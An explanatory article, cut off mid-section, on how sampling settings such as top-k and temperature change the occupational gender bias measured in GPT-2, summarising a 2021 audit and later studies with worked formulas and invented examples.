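# How sampling settings change the occupational gender bias measured in GPT-2

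## What is measured when GPT-2 completes "The woman works as a"?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI released it in four sizes during 2019, and researchers soon began to test it for occupational gender bias, a tendency to connect men with some jobs and women with others. In the usual test, they have the model finish an opening (the prompt) such as "The woman works as a" many times, do the same with "The man works as a", and compare the jobs in the finished sentences (the completions). The jobs differ, often along familiar stereotypes. But GPT-2 itself only produces probabilities for the next word. Separate software picks the words, following settings that the user can change, so the size of the measured difference depends on those settings as well as on the model.

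### How GPT-2 writes

GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word from all the words before it, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The training text came from about 8 million web pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on the model by Radford, Wu and colleagues, explains that the pages were collected from links on the discussion site Reddit with at least three "karma" points, and that all Wikipedia pages were removed. Nobody labelled the text or marked which sentences were about men, women or work, so any connection GPT-2 has between gender and jobs comes from how those pages put the words together.

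OpenAI lists the four sizes of GPT-2 at 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1,558 million parameters, the values that are set during training. The smallest matters most for the job test, partly because so many people use it. Its page on Hugging Face, *GPT-2*, shows about 10.1 million downloads in a single month from the site, which distributes language models. Older texts call this version the 117-million model because of a counting error, which the developers acknowledge on the code's page, OpenAI's *gpt-2*.

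GPT-2 works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary has 50,257 of them. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several. Given "The woman works as a", the model calculates the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. These probabilities together are called the next-token distribution. Tokens that begin the name of a job will get much of the probability, but "member" and "very" are also possible, and even a comma has a small chance.

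A program then takes one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Columbia University's *Lec 10*, a set of lecture notes on text generation, describes this as a loop that runs until the model produces a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. A two-word job such as "security guard" needs at least two rounds of the loop, so its probability depends on more than one distribution.

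GPT-2 gives the same next-token probabilities for the same opening every time, apart from small rounding differences on large computer systems. So if a thousand completions of "The woman works as a" contain many different jobs, the variety comes from the program's random choice of tokens. The program bases each choice on the model's probabilities, and the sampling settings determine how it uses them.

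### From probabilities to words

The simplest rule, called greedy decoding, is to take the most probable token at every step. It works poorly for open-ended writing. In the Hugging Face tutorial *How to generate text* (2020), GPT-2 continues "I enjoy walking with my cute dog" under this rule and produces the sentence "I'm not sure if I'll ever be able to walk with my dog" twice in a row. A more basic drawback for a test of job titles is that greedy decoding involves no chance, so every run of the same opening returns the same job.

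The alternative is to draw each token at random according to its probability, so that a token with a probability of 5% is drawn 5% of the time. Drawing from all the tokens causes the opposite problem. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave a larger GPT-2 the start of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, and the continuation ended up describing "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge." They attribute this to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together are drawn too often. Once a strange token is drawn, the model bases its later predictions on text that includes it.

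Most programs therefore alter the distribution before drawing from it. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and scales up their probabilities proportionally so that they again add up to 100%. With k = 1, it is the same as greedy decoding. Its weakness is that k stays fixed whatever the distribution looks like. In Hugging Face's worked example, the six most probable words cover about two-thirds of the probability at one step and almost all of it at the next, so the same k excludes sensible words at the first step and lets in unsuitable ones at the second.

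Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens kept changes with the text. With p = 0.92, it keeps nine words at the first step of the tutorial's example and three at the second.

Temperature (T) changes how unequal the token probabilities are without removing any tokens or changing their order. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, while a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. Close to zero, sampling amounts to greedy decoding, and at very high temperatures every token has nearly the same chance. When top-k is also switched on, only the tokens it keeps can be drawn, so with k = 50 and a very high temperature, the program draws almost evenly from the 50 most likely tokens.

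Many users never change the sampling settings. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the documentation for the company's software library, gives the defaults as k = 50, T = 1 and p = 1, which apply once the user has switched sampling on (otherwise the library decodes greedily). The default T and p leave the model's distribution unchanged, but the default k discards 50,207 of the 50,257 tokens at every step. Although most of those tokens have tiny probabilities, discarding them still changes the distribution the model calculated.

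### The test

When it released the largest GPT-2, OpenAI acknowledged that language models have biases and called for standards for studying them. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) had already given GPT-2 openings such as "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as", along with parallel versions for race and sexual orientation, in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*. In the paper's examples, GPT-2 described the man as "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart" and the woman as "a prostitute under the name of Hariya".

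Rather than counting jobs, they measured how favourably each completion presented the person in it, which they called regard, and trained a classifier to score it. Ordinary sentiment software was inadequate for this, as two popular tools rated a sentence about someone who "worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. On openings about work, the new classifier rated more completions as negative for women than for men.

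*Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) audited the small GPT-2 at its default settings, counting job titles directly instead of using a classifier. Its basic pair of openings was "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a". A program submits each opening thousands of times, and other software picks out the job titles, producing a list of titles and counts for each opening. The openings differ by only one word, so if the lists differ by more than chance, that word must have shifted the model's probabilities.

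The way researchers pick out job titles can affect the bias they measure. Some completions contain no job. Among the five that Hugging Face prints for "The White man worked as a", one continues with "mannequin for" and another with "maniser of the". In other completions, the software misses the job, as happened to Kirk and colleagues with "volunteer". The comparison leaves out completions in which the software recognises no job title, and the fraction left out is the title loss. Researchers also have to decide which titles count as the same job. Kirk and colleagues merged "nurse practitioner" with "nurse" but kept "waiter" and "waitress" apart, which builds in some difference between the lists for men and women because the words themselves are gendered.

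### Measuring how widely the jobs spread

Suppose GPT-2 completes each prompt ten times and names one job each time. In this invented example, the "woman" prompt returns nurse five times, waitress three times, and teacher and maid once each. The "man" prompt returns mechanic and guard twice each, and teacher, cook, waiter, manager, janitor and plumber once each. The "woman" completions are concentrated in fewer jobs than the "man" completions. Spread is how widely the completions for one prompt are distributed over job titles, and it can be quantified with four measures.

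The top-five share is the fraction of all returned titles that are among the five most frequent. The example lists have only ten titles each, so I use the top-two share here. Nurse and waitress make up eight of the ten titles on the women's list, or 80%. Mechanic and guard make up 40% of the men's list.

Unique titles are the different job titles in each list, four for the women and eight for the men. The 95% count is the smallest number of different titles that together make up at least 95% of the completions. In a list of ten, it always equals the number of unique titles, because leaving out even one completion lowers the coverage to 90%. In a list of a thousand, the 95% count can be lower, because it may leave out as many as fifty titles that appear only once.

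The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures income inequality. In the job test, titles replace people and their counts replace incomes. A value of 0 means that every title on the list appears equally often, and a value near 1 means that a few titles account for nearly all of the total. With the n counts arranged from smallest to largest, the count in position i is multiplied by (2i − n − 1). The coefficient is the sum of these products divided by n times the total of all the counts. The women's counts are 1, 1, 3 and 5, and the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The products add up to 14, and dividing by 4 × 10 gives 0.35. For the men, the same steps give 12 divided by 8 × 10, or 0.15.

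| Measure (invented lists) | "Woman" opening | "Man" opening |
|---|---|---|
| Top-two share | 80% | 40% |
| Unique titles | 4 | 8 |
| 95% count | 4 | 8 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The Gini coefficient cannot distinguish the most concentrated list of completions from the most varied one. The formula compares only the titles that appear, so if all ten completions were "nurse", the result would be 0 because there would be no other title to compare it with. Ten different jobs would also score 0, because each appears once. The coefficient is therefore unsafe to use on its own wherever the settings push the model towards a single answer.

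### Which jobs, and how many

By all four measures, the women's list is narrower, which is a difference in spread. The measures don't depend on which jobs are listed, so replacing "nurse" with "surgeon" would leave every number in the table unchanged. The lists can also differ in content, meaning which jobs the two openings return. Finding this difference requires checking what share of each job title's mentions came from each opening. In the example, all the mentions of "nurse" came from "woman", both mentions of "mechanic" came from "man", and the mentions of "teacher" were evenly split.

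The differences in spread and content need not change together. If greedy decoding always completes the "woman" opening with "nurse" and the "man" opening with "mechanic", each list has one unique title and a top share of 100%. The lists then don't differ in spread, but they have no jobs in common. If looser settings produce the two lists of ten above, a clear difference in spread appears, while the difference in content shrinks slightly because "teacher" is now on both lists. The same change in settings therefore increases the bias measured by unique titles and reduces the bias measured by shared jobs.

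GPT-2 is the same in both cases, with the same parameters and the same probabilities for the first token after each opening. People who use GPT-2 to write a sentence see only completions, which always depend on both the model and the sampling settings. On that view, the output has no bias until someone chooses the settings. One could also argue that the probabilities are the real object of the test and that top-k and temperature obscure them. If a different k or temperature is enough to change the lists, it is unclear exactly what the test has measured.

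## What did the audit at default settings find?

At its default settings, GPT-2 linked women to a smaller and more stereotypical set of jobs than men. Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford posted this result in February 2021 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They also compared GPT-2's completions with data on the US workforce. The most male and most female jobs were somewhat more mixed in the completions, but the women were concentrated in far fewer jobs.

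Kirk and colleagues wanted to know what bias would reach non-experts who use a model as it comes, so they chose the small GPT-2 and left k and T at their defaults of 50 and 1, varying them only in a short appendix. In May 2021 the small GPT-2 had 526,000 downloads from Hugging Face, about three times as many as the runner-up, XLNet. GPT-3 was newer and stronger, but users had to complete a lengthy application to get access. Most fairness studies of the period also kept the library's defaults or gave little reason for choosing other settings, according to *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*.

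### Collecting the jobs

The audit used 396,000 completions. The two baseline prompts, which mention only a man or a woman, account for 7,000 each. The rest come from prompts that add a group, such as "The Hispanic woman works as a", or that replace the man or woman with a first name. Sheng and colleagues had drawn only 100 completions per prompt. With thousands, the shares of common jobs vary little by chance. For example, a job that makes up 14% of the titles for one prompt would usually stay within a percentage point of that if the experiment were repeated.

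Kirk and colleagues cut each completion off at ten words, to catch the job that comes straight after the prompt. They then ran the sentences through Stanford CoreNLP, a language-analysis program that recognises job titles. Title loss was 10.6% for the prompts that mention a man or a woman, and was broadly similar for both genders. This matters because a program that missed men's rarer jobs more often than women's would have made the men's list look narrower than it was. When a completion named two jobs, as in "The woman works as a waitress and a maid", they counted both.

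For parts of the analysis they also dropped jobs with fewer mentions than 0.25% of the number of completions. For the baseline pair, the cut-off is 35 mentions out of 14,000 completions. The remaining jobs make up 81% of the returned titles, so the comparison of individual jobs leaves out almost a fifth of them.

### Fewer jobs for women

Eight jobs account for half of the women's titles, while 16 account for half of the men's. Covering 90% takes 43 jobs for women and 66 for men. The five most common jobs make up 41% of the women's titles and 24% of the men's, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

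The Gini coefficient differs in the same direction but makes the difference look tiny, at 0.951 for women and 0.933 for men. Both lists have a long tail of jobs that appear only a few times, which pushes the coefficient close to its maximum of 1 however the most common jobs are distributed. The distance from that maximum shows the difference more clearly, since it is 0.049 for women, about a quarter less than the 0.067 for men. Although both measures come from the same completions, a reader who saw only the coefficients could easily conclude that GPT-2 treats men and women almost alike, while one who saw only "8 jobs against 16" would conclude the opposite.

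### Waitresses and security guards

None of the five most common jobs for women is among the five most common for men.

| | GPT-2 completions | US workers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | waitress 14%, nurse 11%, maid 6%, receptionist 5%, teacher 5% | teacher 4%, nurse 4%, secretary or assistant 3%, cashier 3%, manager 3% |
| Top-five share, women | 41% | 17% |
| Men | security guard 8%, manager 5%, waiter 4%, janitor 4%, mechanic 3% | manager 4%, truck driver 4%, construction laborer 2%, retail sales supervisor 2%, laborer or material mover 2% |
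| Top-five share, men | 24% | 14% |

Waiting tables is on both of GPT-2's lists under different names, because Kirk and colleagues counted "waiter" and "waitress" separately. Merging the two would shrink the difference in content but barely change the difference in spread, because the merged job would still make up about 14% of the women's titles and 4% of the men's.

They also charted the 52 jobs above the cut-off, from those that came almost entirely from the "man" prompt to those that came almost entirely from the "woman" prompt. Only writer, reporter and sales representative were roughly neutral. Thirty-three jobs came more often from the "man" prompt, including plumber, truck driver and mechanic as well as software engineer and developer. The 16 that came more often from the "woman" prompt include babysitter, maid and social worker. More than 90% of the mentions of "software engineer"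 came from the "man" prompt, and more than 90% of the mentions of "prostitute" came from the "woman" prompt.

Not every result in the chart matches a stereotype. Cashier is the chart's second most male job, although it is one of the five most common jobs for American women.

For the larger set of prompts, Kirk and colleagues fitted 262 logistic regressions, each estimating how the gender and group named in a prompt change the odds of a particular job. Gender had a statistically significant effect in 59% to 71% of them, depending on the type of group. The additional effect of combining gender with a group was significant in only about a third.

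### Compared with American workers

A model that returns more female nurses than male ones might only be reflecting the labour market. Kirk and colleagues therefore used the US government's Current Population Survey for 2019, which covers 567 occupations. They matched 44 of the 50 jobs that GPT-2 returned most often to occupations in the survey. "Clerk" had no single match because it appears in 25 official categories, and "prostitute" had no match.

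GPT-2 received equal numbers of "man" and "woman" prompts, but men made up 53% of American workers. Multiplying the raw counts for men by 1.06 and those for women by 0.94 corrects for this difference, so a job that both prompts return equally often counts as 47% female.

The comparison then ranks jobs by their share of women, once in the completions and once in the survey. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings match across all pairs of jobs. It is 1 if both rankings put the same job higher in every pair and −1 if they never do. For GPT-2 it was 0.628, which means the rankings agree on about 81% of pairs, ignoring ties.

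Tau doesn't measure the size of the errors, however. The mean squared error for the share of women was 0.0238, which means a typical error of about 15 percentage points (its square root). That is a good match for a model not trained on labour statistics, but the share for a single job can be far from the real figure.

GPT-2 separates men and women by job less sharply than the American labour market does. On average, its share of women was 8.7 points too high in jobs where women are less than a quarter of American workers, and 6.5 points too low in jobs where they are more than three quarters. Exceptions include bus driver, for which GPT-2 returned too few women, and social worker, for which it returned too many.

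Kirk and colleagues suggest that male nurses and female plumbers are over-represented on the web pages GPT-2 learned from because people write more about unusual cases. Simple error may also explain the result. If only 3% of plumbers are women, an estimate can be at most three percentage points too low, so almost any larger error makes the job look more mixed than it is. The audit can't separate these two explanations.

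However, GPT-2 exaggerates the tendency of American women to cluster in fewer occupations than men. The five most common jobs account for 41% of women's job titles in the completions but 17% of employed women in the survey. For men, the figures are 24% and 14%. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 10%, but the five shares in its table add up to 14%.) The paper also cites a 2014 estimate that 44.4% of American women work in their 20 most common occupations, compared with 34.8% of men.

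GPT-2 can exaggerate clustering while understating segregation, as it does with nursing. It assigns nursing to 11% of women, nearly three times the real figure of about 4%, yet women make up a smaller share of its nurses than of real nurses. This means it overproduces male nurses by an even larger factor. Since most nurses are women, producing too many nurses narrows the range of jobs it gives women more than the range it gives men.

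The prompt probably adds to the clustering. Titles such as "accountant" and "electrician" are ungrammatical after "works as a", so GPT-2 will seldom return them directly, and the remaining jobs make up larger shares of the output. The survey has no such restriction. The restriction affects the comparison with American workers more than the comparison between men and women, because the prompts for men and women both end in "a".

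### The harms in question

Kirk and colleagues distinguish representational harm from allocational harm. Representational harm comes from the portrayal itself. A model that keeps describing women as maids and waitresses spreads a demeaning generalisation, even if nobody makes a decision based on it. Allocational harm occurs when people lose an opportunity or resource, for instance because hiring software rates a woman as unsuited to an engineering job.

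The audit bears more directly on representational harm because it examines text. The authors mainly object that GPT-2 returns the same few jobs for women more often than the labour data would support. They do not treat the association of women with secretarial and receptionist jobs as the main problem, since most people in those jobs in the US are women. Clustering also disadvantages women in real life, because industries dominated by women tend to pay less for similar levels of skill.

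The evidence for allocational harm is thinner. The paper cites companies that sell AI for hiring, but the experiments involve no hiring tool and no applicants. When the prompt contained a first name instead of "man" or "woman", the lists for the two genders became much more alike, with writer and consultant at or near the top of both. A CV normally has a name on it and doesn't begin with "The woman", so the baseline prompts may overstate the bias a screening program would show.

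Even a perfect match with the labour market would not settle whether GPT-2 is biased, because the labour market has a history of discrimination. Kirk and colleagues leave open whether a model should reflect existing inequalities or correct for them, but they say more firmly that it should not make them worse. By that standard, GPT-2 fails on the spread of occupations it generates and mostly passes on which occupations they are.

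### Other groups and other models

The remaining prompts combined gender with ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation. Women's jobs were more concentrated in every category, and the lowest Gini coefficient for women (0.951) was above the highest for men (0.942). Religion changed the jobs a good deal, especially for men. For example, GPT-2 gave "monk" as the job for 4% of Buddhist men. The paper covers only two genders. A few trial prompts with "womxn", a term meant to include transgender and non-binary people, produced stereotypes such as "drag queen" or nonsense such as "The womxn works as a battery".

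Kirk and colleagues repeated the test on XLNet, which was trained differently from GPT-2. Six jobs covered half of the women's titles, compared with nine for men. The most common job was maid for women (27%) and carpenter for men (11%). Maid was also among the top five for men, unlike with GPT-2. Title loss was much higher, mainly because XLNet often returned nothing, so these figures are based on fewer completions. XLNet still concentrated women in fewer jobs than men, as GPT-2 did, so the finding is unlikely to be specific to GPT-2.

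Newer models write about women more often than GPT-2 did, but their ranking of jobs by gender has changed much less. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) reversed the test by giving ten models, including GPT-4o, a job and asking for the opening of a story about someone who does it. At least 80% of the main characters were women in 35 of 106 jobs, and at least 80% were men in only 5. The largest GPT-2, which they ran for comparison, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. Kendall's tau between the newer models' rankings and US labour data ranged from 0.34 to 0.66. GPT-2's 0.628 falls within that range, although the two studies used different jobs and tests. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) also found women modestly over-represented on average across 41 occupations, and men most over-represented in manual jobs such as truck driver and electrician.

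Chen and colleagues suspect that the shift comes from the extra training that developers now give models to make them helpful and harmless. Their comparison can't establish this, because GPT-4o differs from GPT-2 in much more than that training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested the idea more directly with OLMo 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each stage raised the odds that the model would make a character a woman, and the final odds were about three times those of the original version. But even the original version made a larger share of characters women than labour statistics show in nearly all of the 84 jobs they checked, so the extra training explains only part of the shift. Carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male at every stage.

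Chen and colleagues also tested all ten newer models at their default settings, because most people use the models with the settings they come with. This is close to the reason given in 2021.

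## How do top-k and temperature change the job probabilities?

At the default settings, the program draws from GPT-2's 50 most probable tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Changing k alters which tokens it can draw, and changing T alters how often it draws each one. Both settings follow short formulas, so anyone with the next-token distributions for the "man" and "woman" prompts can calculate how a new setting affects the first token without generating text. A low temperature and a small k both make the output less varied, but they can move the measured difference between men and women in opposite directions.

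### Temperature and the odds between two jobs

GPT-2 first gives every token a score, known as a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. To turn the logits into probabilities, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total for the whole vocabulary. Temperature comes in just before this step. In the formula that Holtzman and colleagues give, the program divides each logit zᵢ by T, so the probability of drawing token i is

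qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where Σⱼ stands for the sum over all tokens. With T = 1, this is the model's own probability, pᵢ. For any other T, the logits are unnecessary. Since exp(zᵢ) is pᵢ multiplied by a number that is the same for every token, that number cancels, which leaves

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The program applies temperature T by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Hewitt's *Generation Algorithms*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, uses the same version.

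The denominator is the same for every token that could follow a given prompt, so it disappears when one token's probability is divided by another's. That ratio is the odds of one token against the other:

qᵢ/qⱼ = (pᵢ/pⱼ)^(1/T)

In logarithms, log(qᵢ/qⱼ) = log(pᵢ/pⱼ)/T. A temperature of 0.5 therefore doubles the log-odds between any two tokens, and a temperature of 2 halves them.

Suppose GPT-2 gives "nurse" a probability of 0.20 and "manager" 0.05 after "The woman works as a", and the reverse after "The man works as a". The odds of nurse against manager are then 4 for women and 1/4 for men. The ratio of the women's odds to the men's is 16. This odds ratio is a common measure of how strongly gender and job are associated. A temperature of T raises both odds to the power 1/T, so it also raises their ratio to the power 1/T.

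| Temperature | Odds of nurse against manager, women | Odds, men | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 1/16 | 256 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 4 |

Two researchers could therefore report odds ratios of 4 and 256 for the same model and the same pair of jobs. Shares change less: among completions for women that name one of the two jobs, the share naming nurse is 94% at T = 0.5, 80% at T = 1 and 67% at T = 2.

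Commonly used temperatures can greatly increase the odds ratio. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that the usual defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0. At 0.6, the odds ratio of 16 becomes about 102. Mistral, a French AI company, suggests 0.15 for some of its models, which would push the ratio above 100 million. *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation* (Das and Balke, 2022) reports that temperatures above 1 are rare in practice, so users who change the temperature are more likely to enlarge such a difference than to shrink it.

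An odds ratio of exactly 1 stays at 1 at any temperature, but a low temperature can turn a tiny preference into a large one. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.51 and the only alternative 0.49, the program returns the first answer 60% of the time at T = 0.1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.01. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of how models associate places with men and women, describes this effect in a DeepSeek model, where a temperature close to zero widened the gap between answers about a man and a woman even when their log-probabilities were nearly identical.

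### Temperature and spread

Odds compare two jobs at a time, whereas the measures of spread depend on the whole list. Take four jobs for each prompt, and suppose that each is a single token and that nothing else is possible:

| | Most likely | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Woman" prompt | nurse 0.50 | teacher 0.25 | waitress 0.15 | cook 0.10 |
| "Man" prompt | mechanic 0.30 | guard 0.30 | teacher 0.20 | cook 0.20 |

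The top job's share is 0.50 for women and 0.30 for men, a gap of 0.20. At T = 0.5, the program squares every probability and divides each square by the group's total. The women's squares (0.2500, 0.0625, 0.0225 and 0.0100) add up to 0.345, so the share of "nurse" rises to 0.2500/0.345, or 0.72. The men's squares add up to 0.26, so the share of "mechanic" rises to 0.09/0.26, or 0.35. The gap almost doubles, to 0.38. At T = 2, the program takes square roots instead, and the gap falls to about 0.10.

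| Temperature | Top job's share, women | Top job's share, men | Gap | 95% count, women and men | Share of "teacher" mentions from the "woman" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 2 and 4 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 3 and 4 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 4 and 4 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 4 and 4 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 4 and 4 | 51% |

The gap grows at low temperatures because only the women's list has one job that is clearly the most likely. "Nurse" is twice as likely as "teacher" at T = 1 and four times as likely at T = 0.5, while "mechanic" and "guard" stay equally likely. The 95% count is the same for both lists at T = 1 but clearly different at T = 0.25. The number of unique titles doesn't change in the same way, because temperature never reduces a probability to zero. All four jobs remain possible for both prompts, although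 a small sample of completions may miss the rarest.

The last column shows that "teacher" comes slightly more often from the "woman" prompt at T = 1, but more often from the "man" prompt at T = 0.25. A single job's share can reverse like this because it also depends on the other jobs in the list, whereas the odds between two jobs can't. As the temperature falls, "teacher" loses probability to "nurse" on the women's list faster than it does to "mechanic" and "guard" on the men's. Kirk and colleagues used this kind of share to chart which jobs are male and which are female, so a job near the middle of the chart could change sides with the temperature.

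### Why programs discard tokens

Top-k came from research on story writing. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) trained a model to write stories and had it draw each word from the ten most likely candidates. They had tried beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best, but it tended to produce stock phrases and repetition. Drawing from the full vocabulary let in very unlikely words. OpenAI adopted top-k for GPT-2, with k around 40.

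Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p a year later because no single k suits every point in a text. They noted that a large k can raise the probability of unsuitable tokens, because rescaling raises the probability of every token that remains. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical justification for discarding unlikely tokens in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that removing every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token has a nonzero probability of occurring in human text, despite errors in the model's estimates.

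All of this work was about producing readable text. The effect of truncation on a comparison between men and women is a by-product.

### What top-k does to the two lists

Let Z be the total probability of the k most likely tokens, also called the retained mass. Top-k sampling then follows a simple rule:

qᵢ = pᵢ/Z if token i is among the k most likely, and qᵢ = 0 otherwise

For each prompt, top-k divides the probabilities of both jobs in a surviving pair by the same Z, so the odds between them don't change. The odds ratio for nurse and manager stays at 16 for any k that keeps both jobs after both prompts. If k is small enough to remove "manager" from the women's list but not from the men's, the ratio becomes infinite.

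The share of probability that top-k keeps can differ between the prompts. Suppose that the 50 most likely tokens hold 80% of the probability after "The woman works as a" and 65% after "The man works as a". These numbers are invented, but a narrower range of jobs for women would tend to produce a difference in this direction. Rescaling makes each remaining token 1.25 times as likely after the "woman" prompt and 1.54 times as likely after the "man" prompt. If "teacher" has a probability of 2% after both prompts, top-k raises it to 2.5% for women and 3.1% for men. With equal numbers of samples from each prompt, 55% of the mentions of "teacher" would then come from the "man" prompt, although the model originally gave the job the same probability after both.

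Jobs near the cut-off can change much more. Suppose "plumber" is the 40th most likely token for men, with a probability of 0.4%, and the 60th for women, with 0.2%. Without truncation, 7,000 completions of each prompt would contain about 28 male plumbers and 14 female ones. With k = 50, the expected numbers are 43 and 0, apart from any plumbers that turn up later in a sentence, so a job that is twice as likely for men looks exclusively male. This could explain some of the one-sidedness of rarer jobs in the 2021 audit, but not the results for common jobs such as nurse, which are far from the cut-off.

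Top-k also changes the difference in spread. With k = 2, the four-job lists shrink to nurse and teacher for women and to mechanic and guard for men. These jobs held 0.75 of the women's probability and 0.60 of the men's, so the top shares become 0.67 and 0.50 after rescaling. The gap between them falls from 0.20 to 0.17, whereas halving the temperature raised it to 0.38. A flatter list keeps less of its probability under the same k, so the probabilities of its remaining jobs are scaled up by a larger factor. The ratio of the women's top share to the men's falls from 1.67 to 1.33, and it will fall for any k that retains less of the men's probability than of the women's.

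Meanwhile, the difference in content becomes total. The full lists have "teacher" and "cook" in common, and the shortened lists share nothing.

A fixed k also makes the two lists the same length, at least for the first token, while top-p lets their lengths differ. With p = 0.7, the women's list keeps two jobs, with a combined probability of 0.75, and the men's list keeps three, because its top two total less than 0.7. Top-p therefore shows a difference in concentration as a difference in the number of jobs, and top-k hides that difference. Top-p also limits the rescaling, because the retained mass is never less than p. At p = 0.9, no token can become more than 1.11 times as likely. Holtzman and colleagues observe that under top-k the scaling factor "can vary wildly" from one step to the next.

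### Both settings together

As La Rosa points out, top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature because temperature doesn't change their ranking. The program can also apply the two settings in either order and get the same result. With both on, it raises each of the k largest probabilities to the power 1/T, then divides each result by the sum of the results.

The order of temperature and truncation does matter for top-p. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note that Hugging Face's library applies temperature first by default, while llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, truncates first. When they applied temperature first and raised T from 1 to 2 in ten recent models, the median number of tokens that top-p kept at p = 0.9 rose from 2 to about 90,000, while top-k with k = 50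 still kept about 50. Kirk and colleagues did not use top-p, so this does not affect their temperature tests.

Those tests went as high as T = 100, where k = 50 has a very large effect. If each of the 50 most likely tokens had a logit 15 points above every other token, they would receive nearly all the draws at T = 1. At T = 10 without top-k, each would be only exp(15/10), or about 4.5, times as likely as any other token. Because there are 50,207 other tokens, the top 50 would then receive less than half a percent of the draws. With k = 50 they would receive every draw, so results at these temperatures reflect both settings and show little about the effect of temperature alone.

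### The extremes

With k = 1, or greedy decoding, the lists for men and women can't differ in spread, and Kirk and colleagues found no difference when they tried it. The jobs on the two lists either differ completely, as with nurse and mechanic, or not at all. They can be identical even when the model gives men and women different job probabilities, because two prompts can share the same most likely job but differ in the rest. For example, if "teacher" has a probability of 0.30 for both, followed by "nurse" at 0.29 for women and "mechanic" at 0.29 for men, greedy decoding returns only "teacher" for both.

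A temperature close to zero leads to the same result, but the difference in spread may grow before it disappears. In the four-job example, the difference never disappears, because "mechanic" and "guard" are exactly tied and keep sharing the men's completions equally. Exact ties are unlikely in a real model. If "mechanic" instead has 0.31 and "guard" 0.29, the gap between the women's top share and the men's is 0.19 at T = 1 and 0.46 at T = 0.25. It then falls to 0.35 at T = 0.1 and to about 0.001 at T = 0.01. Lowering the temperature can therefore increase or reduce the difference in spread, depending on how far ahead the leading job is on each list and how low the temperature goes.

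At the other extreme, with k = 50 and a very high temperature, the draw is closer to even when the gap between the logits of the first and fiftieth tokens is smaller, because the first token is exp(gap/T) times as likely as the fiftieth. A gap of 5 would be reasonable for this prompt, since at T = 1 it corresponds to about 15% for the first token and 0.1% for the fiftieth.

| Temperature | exp(5/T), first token against fiftieth | Highest possible share of the first token |
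|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | depends on the other 48 tokens |
| 10 | 1.65 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1.11 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 1.05 | 2.1% |

In a perfectly even draw, each token would have a 2% share. Most of the flattening has therefore happened by T = 10, and raising the temperature to 100 changes very little. Kirk and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.1, 1, 10, 50 and 100, so their last three tests are nearly the same. They tried nothing between 1 and 10, or between 0.1 and 1, where most users set the temperature.

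Drawing evenly from 50 tokens removes any difference between the two prompts in how spread out the first tokens are, but some of the difference in content remains because the 50 most likely tokens still depend on the prompt. If the prompts share 40 of them, a fifth of the draws for each gender are tokens that the other prompt can't produce. Many of the 50 won't begin a job title. Words such as "member" and "very" may be much less likely than "nurse" at T = 1, but they come up almost as often at T = 100.

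### Titles with more than one token

So far, each job has been a single token. "Security guard", the most common job for men in the audit, needs at least two, and the settings act on each of them separately. The probability of the full title is the probability of "security" after the prompt multiplied by the probability of "guard" after "security". It's tempting to think that temperature simply raises this product to the power 1/T. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call that a common misconception. A short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows what happens instead:

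probability of the title at temperature T = p(title)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂)

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the totals the program divides by at the first and second steps. Z₁ is the same for every title after a given prompt. Z₂ depends on the first token, so it differs from title to title and doesn't cancel when two titles are compared.

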